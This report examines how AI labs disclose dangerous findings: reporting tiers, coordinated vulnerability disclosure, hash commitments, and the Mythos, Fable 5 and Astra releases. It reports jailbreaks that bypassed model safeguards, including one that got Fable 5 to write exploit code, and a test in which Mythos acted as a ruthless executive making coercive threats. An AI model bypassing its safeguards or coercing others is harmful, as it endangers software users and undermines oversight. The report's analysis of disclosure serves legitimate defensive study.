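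The Partnership on AI also describes several ways to delay a publication. Researchers can wait until safeguards are ready, or until an event changes the balance of risks and benefits, such as a rival being about to publish. They can also announce a date to release the work or to reconsider releasing it. Announcing a date lets outsiders complain if the researchers miss it.

The fifth recommendation is the easiest to trace because conferences publish their rules. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021, shortly before the recommendations appeared. It also has separate ethics reviewers for papers that raise concerns, much as the sixth recommendation proposes.

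Computer security conferences have gone further. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six of them. All six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require an ethics section in every paper, and USENIX also asks authors to describe how they reduced each harm or to list the harms that remain. Two of the other conferences give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. Only two of the six specifically address misuse by third parties, and neither does so for every paper.

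The recommendations for research groups are harder to assess. Some companies already reviewed their research internally in 2021, but they rarely published the details. Nobody has a good measure of whether researchers now get praise for pointing out risks in their own work.

### Who should see the results of a biological safety test

Companies face the same choice with the tests they run on their own models. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three reporting tiers, with information moving to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. The Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, based the proposal on discussions with experts.

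The public gets the research question, the general field of biology, an outline of the method, the background of any human participants, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the main results and the study's limitations. This should let scientists judge whether the test was sensible.

Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers, get more information. They may see a full account of who might cause harm and how, the detailed methods, a close interpretation of the results, and the techniques used to get the model's best performance. Experts need this material to improve the tests, but it could also help an attacker.

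The last tier, private, covers specific weaknesses in a model, the data used to train it for biological tasks, and private test questions. Only those who need the information to prevent harm should have it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. The Forum would allow a weakness to be shared more widely once it is fixed, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The experts disagreed about whether to publish the techniques for improving performance, though many wanted to. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a company might disclose how many hours it spent improving performance, or a general principle such as letting the model use tools.

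Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on the test result. For example, a report would normally name the model, but not if the test revealed an unfixed weakness that could seriously increase the danger. Some of the experts thought a company that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more evidence than usual. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

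That makes sense as protection against misuse, but it gives the public the least evidence for the most alarming claims. Also, if a company normally publishes detailed results and then gives only a risk level, readers may guess why, as Flerov did when the fission papers disappeared.

### Sharing the evidence without sharing the capability

Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure for research on AI safety:

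- **Public:** the code, the data where the law allows, the method of evaluation, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties.
- **Public with redactions:** the same material without the dangerous details, together with a recorded reason for removing them.
- **Controlled access:** the sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders who repeat the study or try to break its conclusions.
- **Delayed release:** the researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why, and publish it when the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists.

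The aim is to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a dangerous ability. Navaie compares this with medicine, where a drug company publishes its trial plans and reports of side effects but keeps the manufacturing process secret. The two are harder to separate in AI, because the instructions that prove a model can do something may also show others how to make it do so.

A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would decide which level of the ladder applies. It would have to record that decision, who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public log entry that lists the categories of withheld material without revealing their contents. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a committee with at least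 half its members new to the case would then review it.

Navaie's rules address the suspicion that companies cite "information hazard" as a cover for commercial secrecy. The Forum's tiers have no public log or appeal process. Its private tier includes training data partly for proprietary reasons, so an outsider could not tell whether a company withheld something for safety or for commercial reasons. Navaie's rules are still a proposal, though, and such committees could be slow or defer to the company that supplies their information.

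### One result under both schemes

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model helps beginners with practical microbiology. It recruits 40 volunteers and randomly gives half of them the model and half a search engine. Each volunteer reads one of 30 private descriptions of yoghurt batches that failed to set and tries to identify the cause. Fourteen of the 20 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with 8 of the 20 with the search engine. During the trial, the staff also discover a phrase that makes the model ignore its instruction not to recommend brands.

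Nothing here is dangerous, so the company could publish everything. If it instead handled the study as it would a study of pathogens, the two schemes might work as follows:

| Part of the study | Frontier Model Forum | Navaie's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| The design, the scores and one sample batch | Public | Public |
| The full instructions given to the model | Trusted networks | Public, with sensitive passages removed and the reason recorded |
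| The other 29 batches | Private, for the developer, evaluators and security agencies that need them | Controlled access, so that a vetted team can repeat the trial |
| The phrase that defeats the brand rule | Private until repaired, or for a set period | Delayed release, with an immediate announcement that such a phrase exists |

Both schemes would publish the scores. The model's users did 30 percentage points better, but with so few volunteers the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 59 points. Readers can calculate this from the four numbers. If the company announced only that its model "significantly helps beginners", they would not know that the true effect might be almost zero.

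The schemes differ most over what a company should disclose and to whom. Under the Forum's proposal, the company could tell trusted networks that a model has a weakness, without naming the model or the method. Navaie would have it tell the public that it is withholding something. For an ordinary weakness in a chatbot, Navaie's approach seems better, because attackers already assume that such weaknesses exist and learn little from hearing about another. The Forum's caution is easier to justify when the discovery would surprise an expert or point to an unfamiliar biological threat.

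### What researchers actually report

Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems, usually to test security. They found 35 through a database search and the other 19 among papers that cited two early works in the field, one of which was their own.

Happe coded each paper on eleven points, such as whether it recognised possible misuse, how the authors controlled the experiment, whether they released the code, and what advice they gave defenders. Most points could be marked explicit, partial or absent, and four could also be marked "not applicable". Happe discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

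Of the 54 papers, 31 (57 per cent) recognised that others could misuse the work. Only 8 (15 per cent) reported a specific countermeasure, which could be reporting a new flaw to those who could fix it, restricting access for security reasons, or advising defenders specifically on attacks by language models. Counting general advice, such as tightening a system's settings, raises the total to 17. Of the 31 papers that recognised the danger, 15 reported neither kind of countermeasure.

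By contrast, 49 papers described precautions during the experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated network. These protect the laboratory and its immediate surroundings, but they do not prevent misuse by someone who later downloads the agent. The code for 21 papers was public, and only 4 papers reported withholding code or limiting access to it for security reasons.

Nine papers reported bypassing a language model's safeguards, but none mentioned telling the company that made the model. This is a missed opportunity because, unlike with fake video, there is an obvious organisation to notify. Happe and Cito want researchers to report these cases as they would software flaws, and to give the company time to respond before publishing.

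The study measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. Another 23 papers did not state whether their code was available, and some of those authors may have withheld it as a precaution. Happe and Cito therefore also made a very charitable estimate, counting every unreleased agent and all general advice as countermeasures. This gave 38 papers with countermeasures, but it assumes motives that authors never stated.

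Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the study cannot show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito doubt the rules will be enough, because an author can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. They recommend asking authors what steps prevent misuse and what harm remains. An ethics section that changes nothing about a release could create a false sense of security, which the Partnership on AI had listed among the risks of its own recommendations.

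### What outsiders lose when details are missing

Redaction makes a claim harder to check. In the yoghurt trial, the published scores let readers see how uncertain the result is, but not whether the 29 unpublished batches were unusually easy for the model. The company might have trained the model on similar questions, or run five trials and reported the best one. Readers can't tell from the published report whether a company withheld details to protect the public or to hide a poor test.

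Defenders of redaction reply that vetted evaluators can do the checking. In the yoghurt case, they could inspect all 30 batches, look for earlier trials and repeat the experiment with new volunteers. The public would then have an independent opinion without receiving the sensitive material. This is a good answer if the evaluators get enough access to challenge the company's conclusions.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that evaluators usually get black-box access: they can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. They also tend to receive little technical information. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

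Limits on evaluators' access and time can lead them to understate or overstate a model's dangers. A model may refuse a request that it could easily carry out, so an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability unless the company supplies a version without refusals. An evaluator without time to repeat a surprising test may overstate the danger. The paper proposes three levels of access. The lowest might suit a minor update to a low-risk model. The highest would let evaluators inspect and retrain the model, and might suit cases where the decision to release depends on their results.

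An evaluator with more access who tests models for several companies may also reveal one company's secrets to another, even unintentionally. Other industries manage similar risks with accounts that expire, records of which files each person opened, and rooms where auditors read documents without taking copies. These measures take staff time, and a longer evaluation may delay a release.

The public cannot check the result for itself, even when the evaluator is well equipped, so people have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. That is difficult if the company chose the evaluator and can veto the report. A short public statement would help if it gave the evaluator's own conclusion, the access and time the evaluator had, who paid for the work, and whether the company removed anything.

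## How can a laboratory prove a dangerous finding without publishing it?

Security researchers also have to withhold details that outsiders would need to check a claim, because attackers could use them too. They usually publish the details within months, once a fix exists. Anthropic relied on this custom in April 2026, when it described only a few of the thousands of serious flaws it said Claude Mythos Preview had found.

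### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maintainers first and publishing later. For the flaw in the image library, it would run like this:

1. The laboratory confirms that the flaw is real and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. It sends this report privately to the library's maintainers and tells them when it will publish.
3. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and release it.
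4. Users install the patch. Until they do, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong.
5. The laboratory publishes the details, so other researchers can check the claim and other programmers can avoid the mistake.

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, put a deadline in every report it sent. The report would become public after 90 days or, if the flaw was patched before then, 30 days after the patch.

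Software companies have reasons to delay fixing a flaw. Writing and testing a patch costs money, and customers who don't know about the flaw can't complain about it. A researcher can give the company a reason to hurry by setting a deadline, then publishing the details if there is still no patch. But this pressure works by putting the company's customers at risk, because criminals can use those details against them. When the software is free, the person under pressure may be an unpaid volunteer.

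Whether a deadline helps depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws. Without a deadline, every patch takes six months. With a 90-day deadline, vendors patch 80 just in time, and the researchers publish the other 20 before a patch exists. The table shows the number of flaws that attackers learn about before they are patched.

| Chance that attackers find a given flaw in any month | No deadline | 90-day deadline |
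|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17 | 27 |
| 20% | 74 | 59 |

The deadline does more harm than good if attackers rarely find the same flaws, because the 20 published flaws then outnumber the ones it saves. If attackers often find the same flaws, the deadline is better, and cutting it to 30 days would help further, provided vendors could patch at least 52 of the 100 in that time. The example counts all flaws as equally serious and leaves out one benefit of publication: users who hear about an unpatched flaw can switch the software off.

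### Fixed dates and open-ended ones

When Anthropic announced Mythos, its policy was to publish a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this as the software industry's longstanding convention. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no date and usually allows publication only with the vendor's consent. OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or act diligently, or if the law or the public interest requires it.

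*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains why OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosure. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. An open-ended timeline also spares volunteers an arbitrary deadline and avoids exposing users just because a maintainer was slow. But without a deadline, outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has waited too long. The policy also states that it does not "form the basis for reliance by any party".

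A fixed publication date matters more for an AI company than for an ordinary security firm, because the flaws are also the AI company's evidence that its model is dangerous. If the company can postpone publication indefinitely, it never has to show that evidence.

Events since then have strengthened the case for deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons why Project Zero abandoned its old rule in November. Language models make it more likely that several people, some of them criminals, will find the same flaw. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the 30-day delay after a patch protected nobody and gave users a false sense of secrecy. Finally, the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate over each one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working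 exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that outsiders independently found and published within hours of the start of a secrecy period, before anyone had a patch ready.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines. The rules now compare as follows:

| Organisation | Deadline if there is no patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for flaws reported before 2027 | 90 days | Waits about 45 days |
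| Anthropic, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Waits 30 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | No extra wait; the same deadline applies |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | None | No set wait |

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and it may grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

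Vendors warned Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose unpatched flaws to attackers. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) also reports a worry that vendors would fix flaws Project Zero had reported before more serious ones reported by others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that some vendors might give up altogether. Project Zero is phasing in the shorter deadlines over more than a year, which addresses the concern about an abrupt change but not the one about priorities.

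The two organisations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should change the deadline. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because attackers are no more likely to find a severe one. Anthropic gives severe flaws less time. That makes sense if the deadline speeds up the patch, since each day of delay harms users more when the flaw is severe. But if the patch doesn't arrive in time, publishing a severe flaw does the most damage.

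Researchers can announce that a flaw exists before the disclosure deadline without giving the details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and its deadline. Customers then know that a patch should be coming, but attackers also learn which product to examine, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. The announcement probably gives away very little if attackers already study the product constantly, but it would give away more if the product were an obscure image library.

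### How a hash commitment works

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported on 7 April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. They described several flaws only in general terms and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hash commitments for those flaws.

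A hash function is a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the document. Anthropic used a public standard called SHA-3, in a version that produces 56 characters. The procedure has four steps:

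1. **Commit.** The laboratory writes a report on the flaw, calculates its hash and publishes only the hash.
2. **Wait.** The maintainers patch the flaw and users install the patch.
3. **Reveal.** The laboratory publishes the report exactly as it first wrote it.
4. **Check.** Anyone can calculate the hash of the published report. If it matches the earlier hash, the laboratory has not changed the report.

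To cheat, the laboratory would need to prepare two different reports with the same hash and later reveal whichever suited it. With a hash of this length, finding such a pair would take roughly 2^112 attempts, or more than 160 million years at a billion billion attempts a second.

An outsider can guess a short document much more easily than a long one. Suppose the laboratory commits to the sentence "Our model found flaws in 40 of 100 test programs." An outsider can write out all 101 versions of the sentence, from 0 to 100, calculate their hashes and see which one matches. The laboratory prevents this by adding a long random number to the sentence before calculating the hash, because an outsider could not feasibly guess that number too. When it reveals the sentence, the laboratory also publishes the number.

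A full report on a software flaw is harder to guess because nobody else would describe the flaw in exactly the same words. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the document behind its later commitments contains, which is the project's name, the location of the flaw, a technical description and steps to reproduce it. The list does not include a random number added for secrecy, but a long and specific enough description should serve the same purpose.

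### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that someone had this exact document when the hash became public. A company can edit its own web page, so outsiders can establish that date only from a copy of the hash that the company could not have altered. Anthropic now lists its hashes on a ledger, but the commitment dates there come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first published the hash. A sceptic should therefore rely on the oldest independent copy.

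The hash proves nothing about the quality of the document, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Even after the reveal, a matching hash does not show that the flaw is serious or that a model found it without help. Experts can test the flaw on the old version of the software to find out whether it is real and how much damage it could do, but they need records of the model's work to find out how much human help it had.

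A hash also does not show how a company chose which reports to reveal. A company could publish 100 hashes, reveal the ten most impressive reports and stay quiet about the rest. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because the company promises never to remove a hash, so outsiders can count the documents it has not revealed. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger keeps only the hash and the date, so readers cannot tell whether the finding was a harmless duplicate or an embarrassing mistake.

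Selecting which findings to include can greatly change how accurate a model's severity ratings appear. By May 2026, reviewers had confirmed that 1,587 of the open-source flaws the model rated high or critical were real, and they agreed with that rating for 69 per cent of them. In the review figures Anthropic published with its November ledger, outside firms agreed with the rating for 1,373 of 1,430 flaws the model had rated high or critical, or 96 per cent. The model may have improved at judging severity. But the November figures cover only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws, so many that reviewers downgraded may be missing. Readers could not determine which explanation is right by checking the hashes, even if they all matched.

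Carlini and colleagues also offered evidence that needed no secrecy. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as promising and turned more than half of those into working attacks. Anthropic published two of the attacks in full because patches had been available for over a year. These attacks show the model's ability without endangering many users, but they are weaker evidence about new flaws, because the training data might have included information about the old ones.

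### Did Anthropic reveal the documents on time?

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, that deadline fell no later than 20 August. The report still showed the hashes on 23 May, about three months before that date.

Readers cannot tell from the November ledger whether Anthropic met the limit. The ledger uses a longer version of SHA-3 and a new document format, so none of the April hashes can match an entry on it, even for the same flaw. Readers would need the original documents to check against the April hashes.

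Anthropic has missed other deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings in June that were past the 90-day limit and still secret, with 168 more due within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He also noticed that the ledger omitted the one Mythos flaw with a public identifier in the April report and did not show the measurements behind its severity ratings. By November Anthropic had listed the missing flaw.

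Garrity found the policy confusing. In one passage, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. In another, it planned to wait 45 days after the patch. The passages are compatible if Anthropic means to share a summary first and the full technical details later. The new policy has shorter periods but nearly the same wording, so the confusion remains.

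Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix high and critical flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. Anthropic had therefore let some deadlines pass without publishing the flaws. It will start publishing those that remain unfixed on 1 January 2027, according to *AI 找漏洞太快*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

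This may have been the safer choice for users, and the policy allows Anthropic to adjust deadlines in unusual circumstances. But a promise to reveal evidence by a certain date is less credible if the company can move the date without announcing it. Anthropic could keep this flexibility and lose less credibility by recording each extension and its reason on the ledger, next to the hash it affects.

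### How many flaws were real, and how many have patches

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 per cent to be real and confirmed 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

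The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November covers flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2 per cent of the flaws they reviewed to be real, including some that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can hardly reach the affected code. That figure doesn't cover the 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the outside check. Anthropic warns that some of those may be mistaken.

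Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. The true figure is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the change. Even if Anthropic had missed as many patches as it counted, the share would be only about 25 per cent.

Timing explains part of the rest, since at least two-thirds of the reports went out after 22 May and many maintainers had not had long to respond. In May Anthropic said that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had finished patching.

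A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic does not count installations. The 629 patches are a better measure of progress than the 37,966 possible flaws, but they don't show how many computers are safer.

### The people who have to fix the flaws

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of more than seven each. The maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down.

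Anthropic's business customers patched flaws much faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for them, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can fix their own code, whereas an open-source flaw usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and then be fixed by a volunteer.

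Anthropic sends a suggested patch with its reports where it can. It also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Both help, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a change will break anything. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up" under the shorter deadlines.

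Maintainers who use AI to keep up may leak secrets in another way. A message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a security project, raises the concern that AI companies train their models on what users type. If a maintainer asks a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw, a later version of the chatbot might help somebody else find it. The message gives no example of this, and some AI services let customers keep their data out of training, but the possibility is another reason to keep secrecy periods short.

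Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic, at its pace so far, would need about 2.4 years to report the backlog of possible software flaws its models had found. The number of unreported flaws grew from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 by November. Some of these are duplicates or mistakes, but rivals' models can find many of the real ones too, and a published hash does not protect the people who use the software.

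### The partners who saw the flaws first

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on the same day as Mythos Preview. The programme gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Its founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and it had about 50 partners by May. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

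At first, partners kept their findings within the programme and passed them to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports critics' objection that a few dozen organisations could see their weaknesses before everyone else. This put outsiders at a disadvantage, because a bank outside the programme might run the same vulnerable software as a bank inside it.

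In May, Anthropic loosened the rules to let partners share findings, tools and advice with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. In CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, an Anthropic spokesperson said there had never been a special Glasswing secrecy agreement. The partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them, and Anthropic had included it in their contracts.

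That explanation is plausible for the details of particular flaws, since a company would not want to publicize hundreds of unpatched flaws in its products. It is much less convincing as a reason to keep tools and general advice secret. The new rules also left sharing to the partners' discretion, so outsiders still depended on a partner choosing to tell them.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme that more security teams and open-source maintainers can apply to join. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Anthropic's ledger covers its own work on open-source software, so outsiders cannot use it to check the survey's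 much larger figure and still have to take the companies' word for it.

### When there is no patch

Hardware is harder to repair than software, and Project Zero has allowed extra time before publishing a few hardware flaws, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, and unlike with the DNA screening software, there is often no repair to wait for.

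A laboratory can still publish the hash of a biological test report on the day it announces the result. But if the report is never safe to publish, the public can never check the hash against it, so the hash gives them no evidence.

The laboratory can instead show the report to a few outsiders, such as a government institute or a vetted evaluator, who could confirm that it matches the public hash and publish their own opinion of the test. The hash would stop the laboratory from showing a milder version to one evaluator than to another, or from rewriting the report after something went wrong. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but would know that they had all judged the same document.

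The laboratory could also hash each part of the report separately, using a different random number for each. It could then reveal the number of volunteers, the scores and the general method immediately, while keeping the dangerous instructions sealed. Readers could check the published parts against their hashes, and a vetted evaluator could check the rest.

Committing to a plan before the test solves part of the selection problem. If a company had to publish the hash of its plan before each run of the yoghurt trial, outsiders could count the hashes and ask about any runs it didn't report. This works only if someone ensures that the company publishes a hash for every run, since a run without one leaves no trace.

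All these methods require the laboratory to keep the sealed document, because without it nobody can check the hash. A document describing a software flaw soon becomes harmless, but one that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous would be worth stealing for as long as the laboratory kept it. In the worst cases, the laboratory may be better off leaving such instructions out, even though evaluators would then have less to check.

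## What happened when laboratories announced models they considered dangerous?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that it was not yet willing to offer to everyone. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and released a version to the general public about nine weeks later. OpenAI warned about its Astra model in August and released it 27 days later. Both companies hosted their models, so they could still change or withdraw them, and in June a US government order led Anthropic to do so.

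### How Mythos Preview reached the public

The public first learned of Anthropic's Mythos model through a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March. A leaked draft of the announcement described Mythos as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities and set out a plan to give defenders early access. When Anthropic made its own announcement twelve days later, on 7 April, it could decide only how much more to disclose.

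Anthropic and some partners had already used Mythos for several weeks to search widely used software for flaws. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, test scores, details of some flaws that maintainers had patched, and hashes for many of the others. The card included unflattering results. In one internal test, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), Mythos acted as a ruthless executive and threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies to control prices.

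Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, access to the model. It could revoke any organisation's access, but partners would still know about the flaws they had found, and the public would still know that a model could find such flaws.

Logan Graham of Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version of Mythos generally available, and that it chose a limited launch after getting feedback on the model. Anthropic did give up sales, but press reports often went further and described Mythos as a product that the company had held back.

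### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, by which time hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But it said a general release would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed.

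About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) with safeguards that block cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders.

This may have been less of a sudden change of mind than it appears. The June post had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones on Fable 5 were blunt, and Anthropic later acknowledged that many users found them too broad. The company seems to have released the model to everyone while blocking most people from using its cyber abilities, instead of waiting until it could reliably tell defenders from attackers.

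Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Its case for release therefore depended on hosting the model itself, so that it could detect successful attacks and shut them down. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

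### Who suspended Fable 5, and why

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, applied inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered its foreign employees.

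Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not ordered it to cut off.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*. The model then identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5.

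This argument from marginal risk is a good one for those flaws, but officials may have worried more about what else a bypass could make possible. Outsiders cannot easily judge because, according to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's own first account, on 12 June, was also incomplete. It mentioned only minor flaws that were already known, and the company described the exploit code later.

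Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was not a good reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said new releases would practically stop if the government applied that standard to every company. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and access was due to begin returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks forbidden uses. It stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques.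 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, endorsed the classifier.

Anthropic could obey the order on the day it arrived because it hosted both models. The suspension also cut off every customer who was using the models lawfully. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and tells AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

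### Giving defenders the results without the model

In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to help more defenders without giving them unrestricted access to it. Business customers of its Claude Security product can select code for Mythos 5 to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, again without giving users unrestricted access.

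Anthropic can withdraw this service as easily as any other hosted product, and a hospital's security team can benefit from it without learning to use a new model. But an attacker could exploit a list of unrepaired flaws. Although Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, anyone can copy the code of an open-source image library, so preventing misuse depends on how well Anthropic and its partners check what people submit.

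### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and builds working attacks on them without human help.
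- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets after a person has given it only a broad goal.

OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and expert opinions on Astra when it published its conclusion. It did not publish any scores, so outsiders could not check the claim, but attackers also learned little from it. OpenAI could still reverse almost every decision about the model, because it had not released it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it planned tests with government agencies. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

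On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The pause applied to the newest models OpenAI intended to release and seems to have ended before the public heard about it. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

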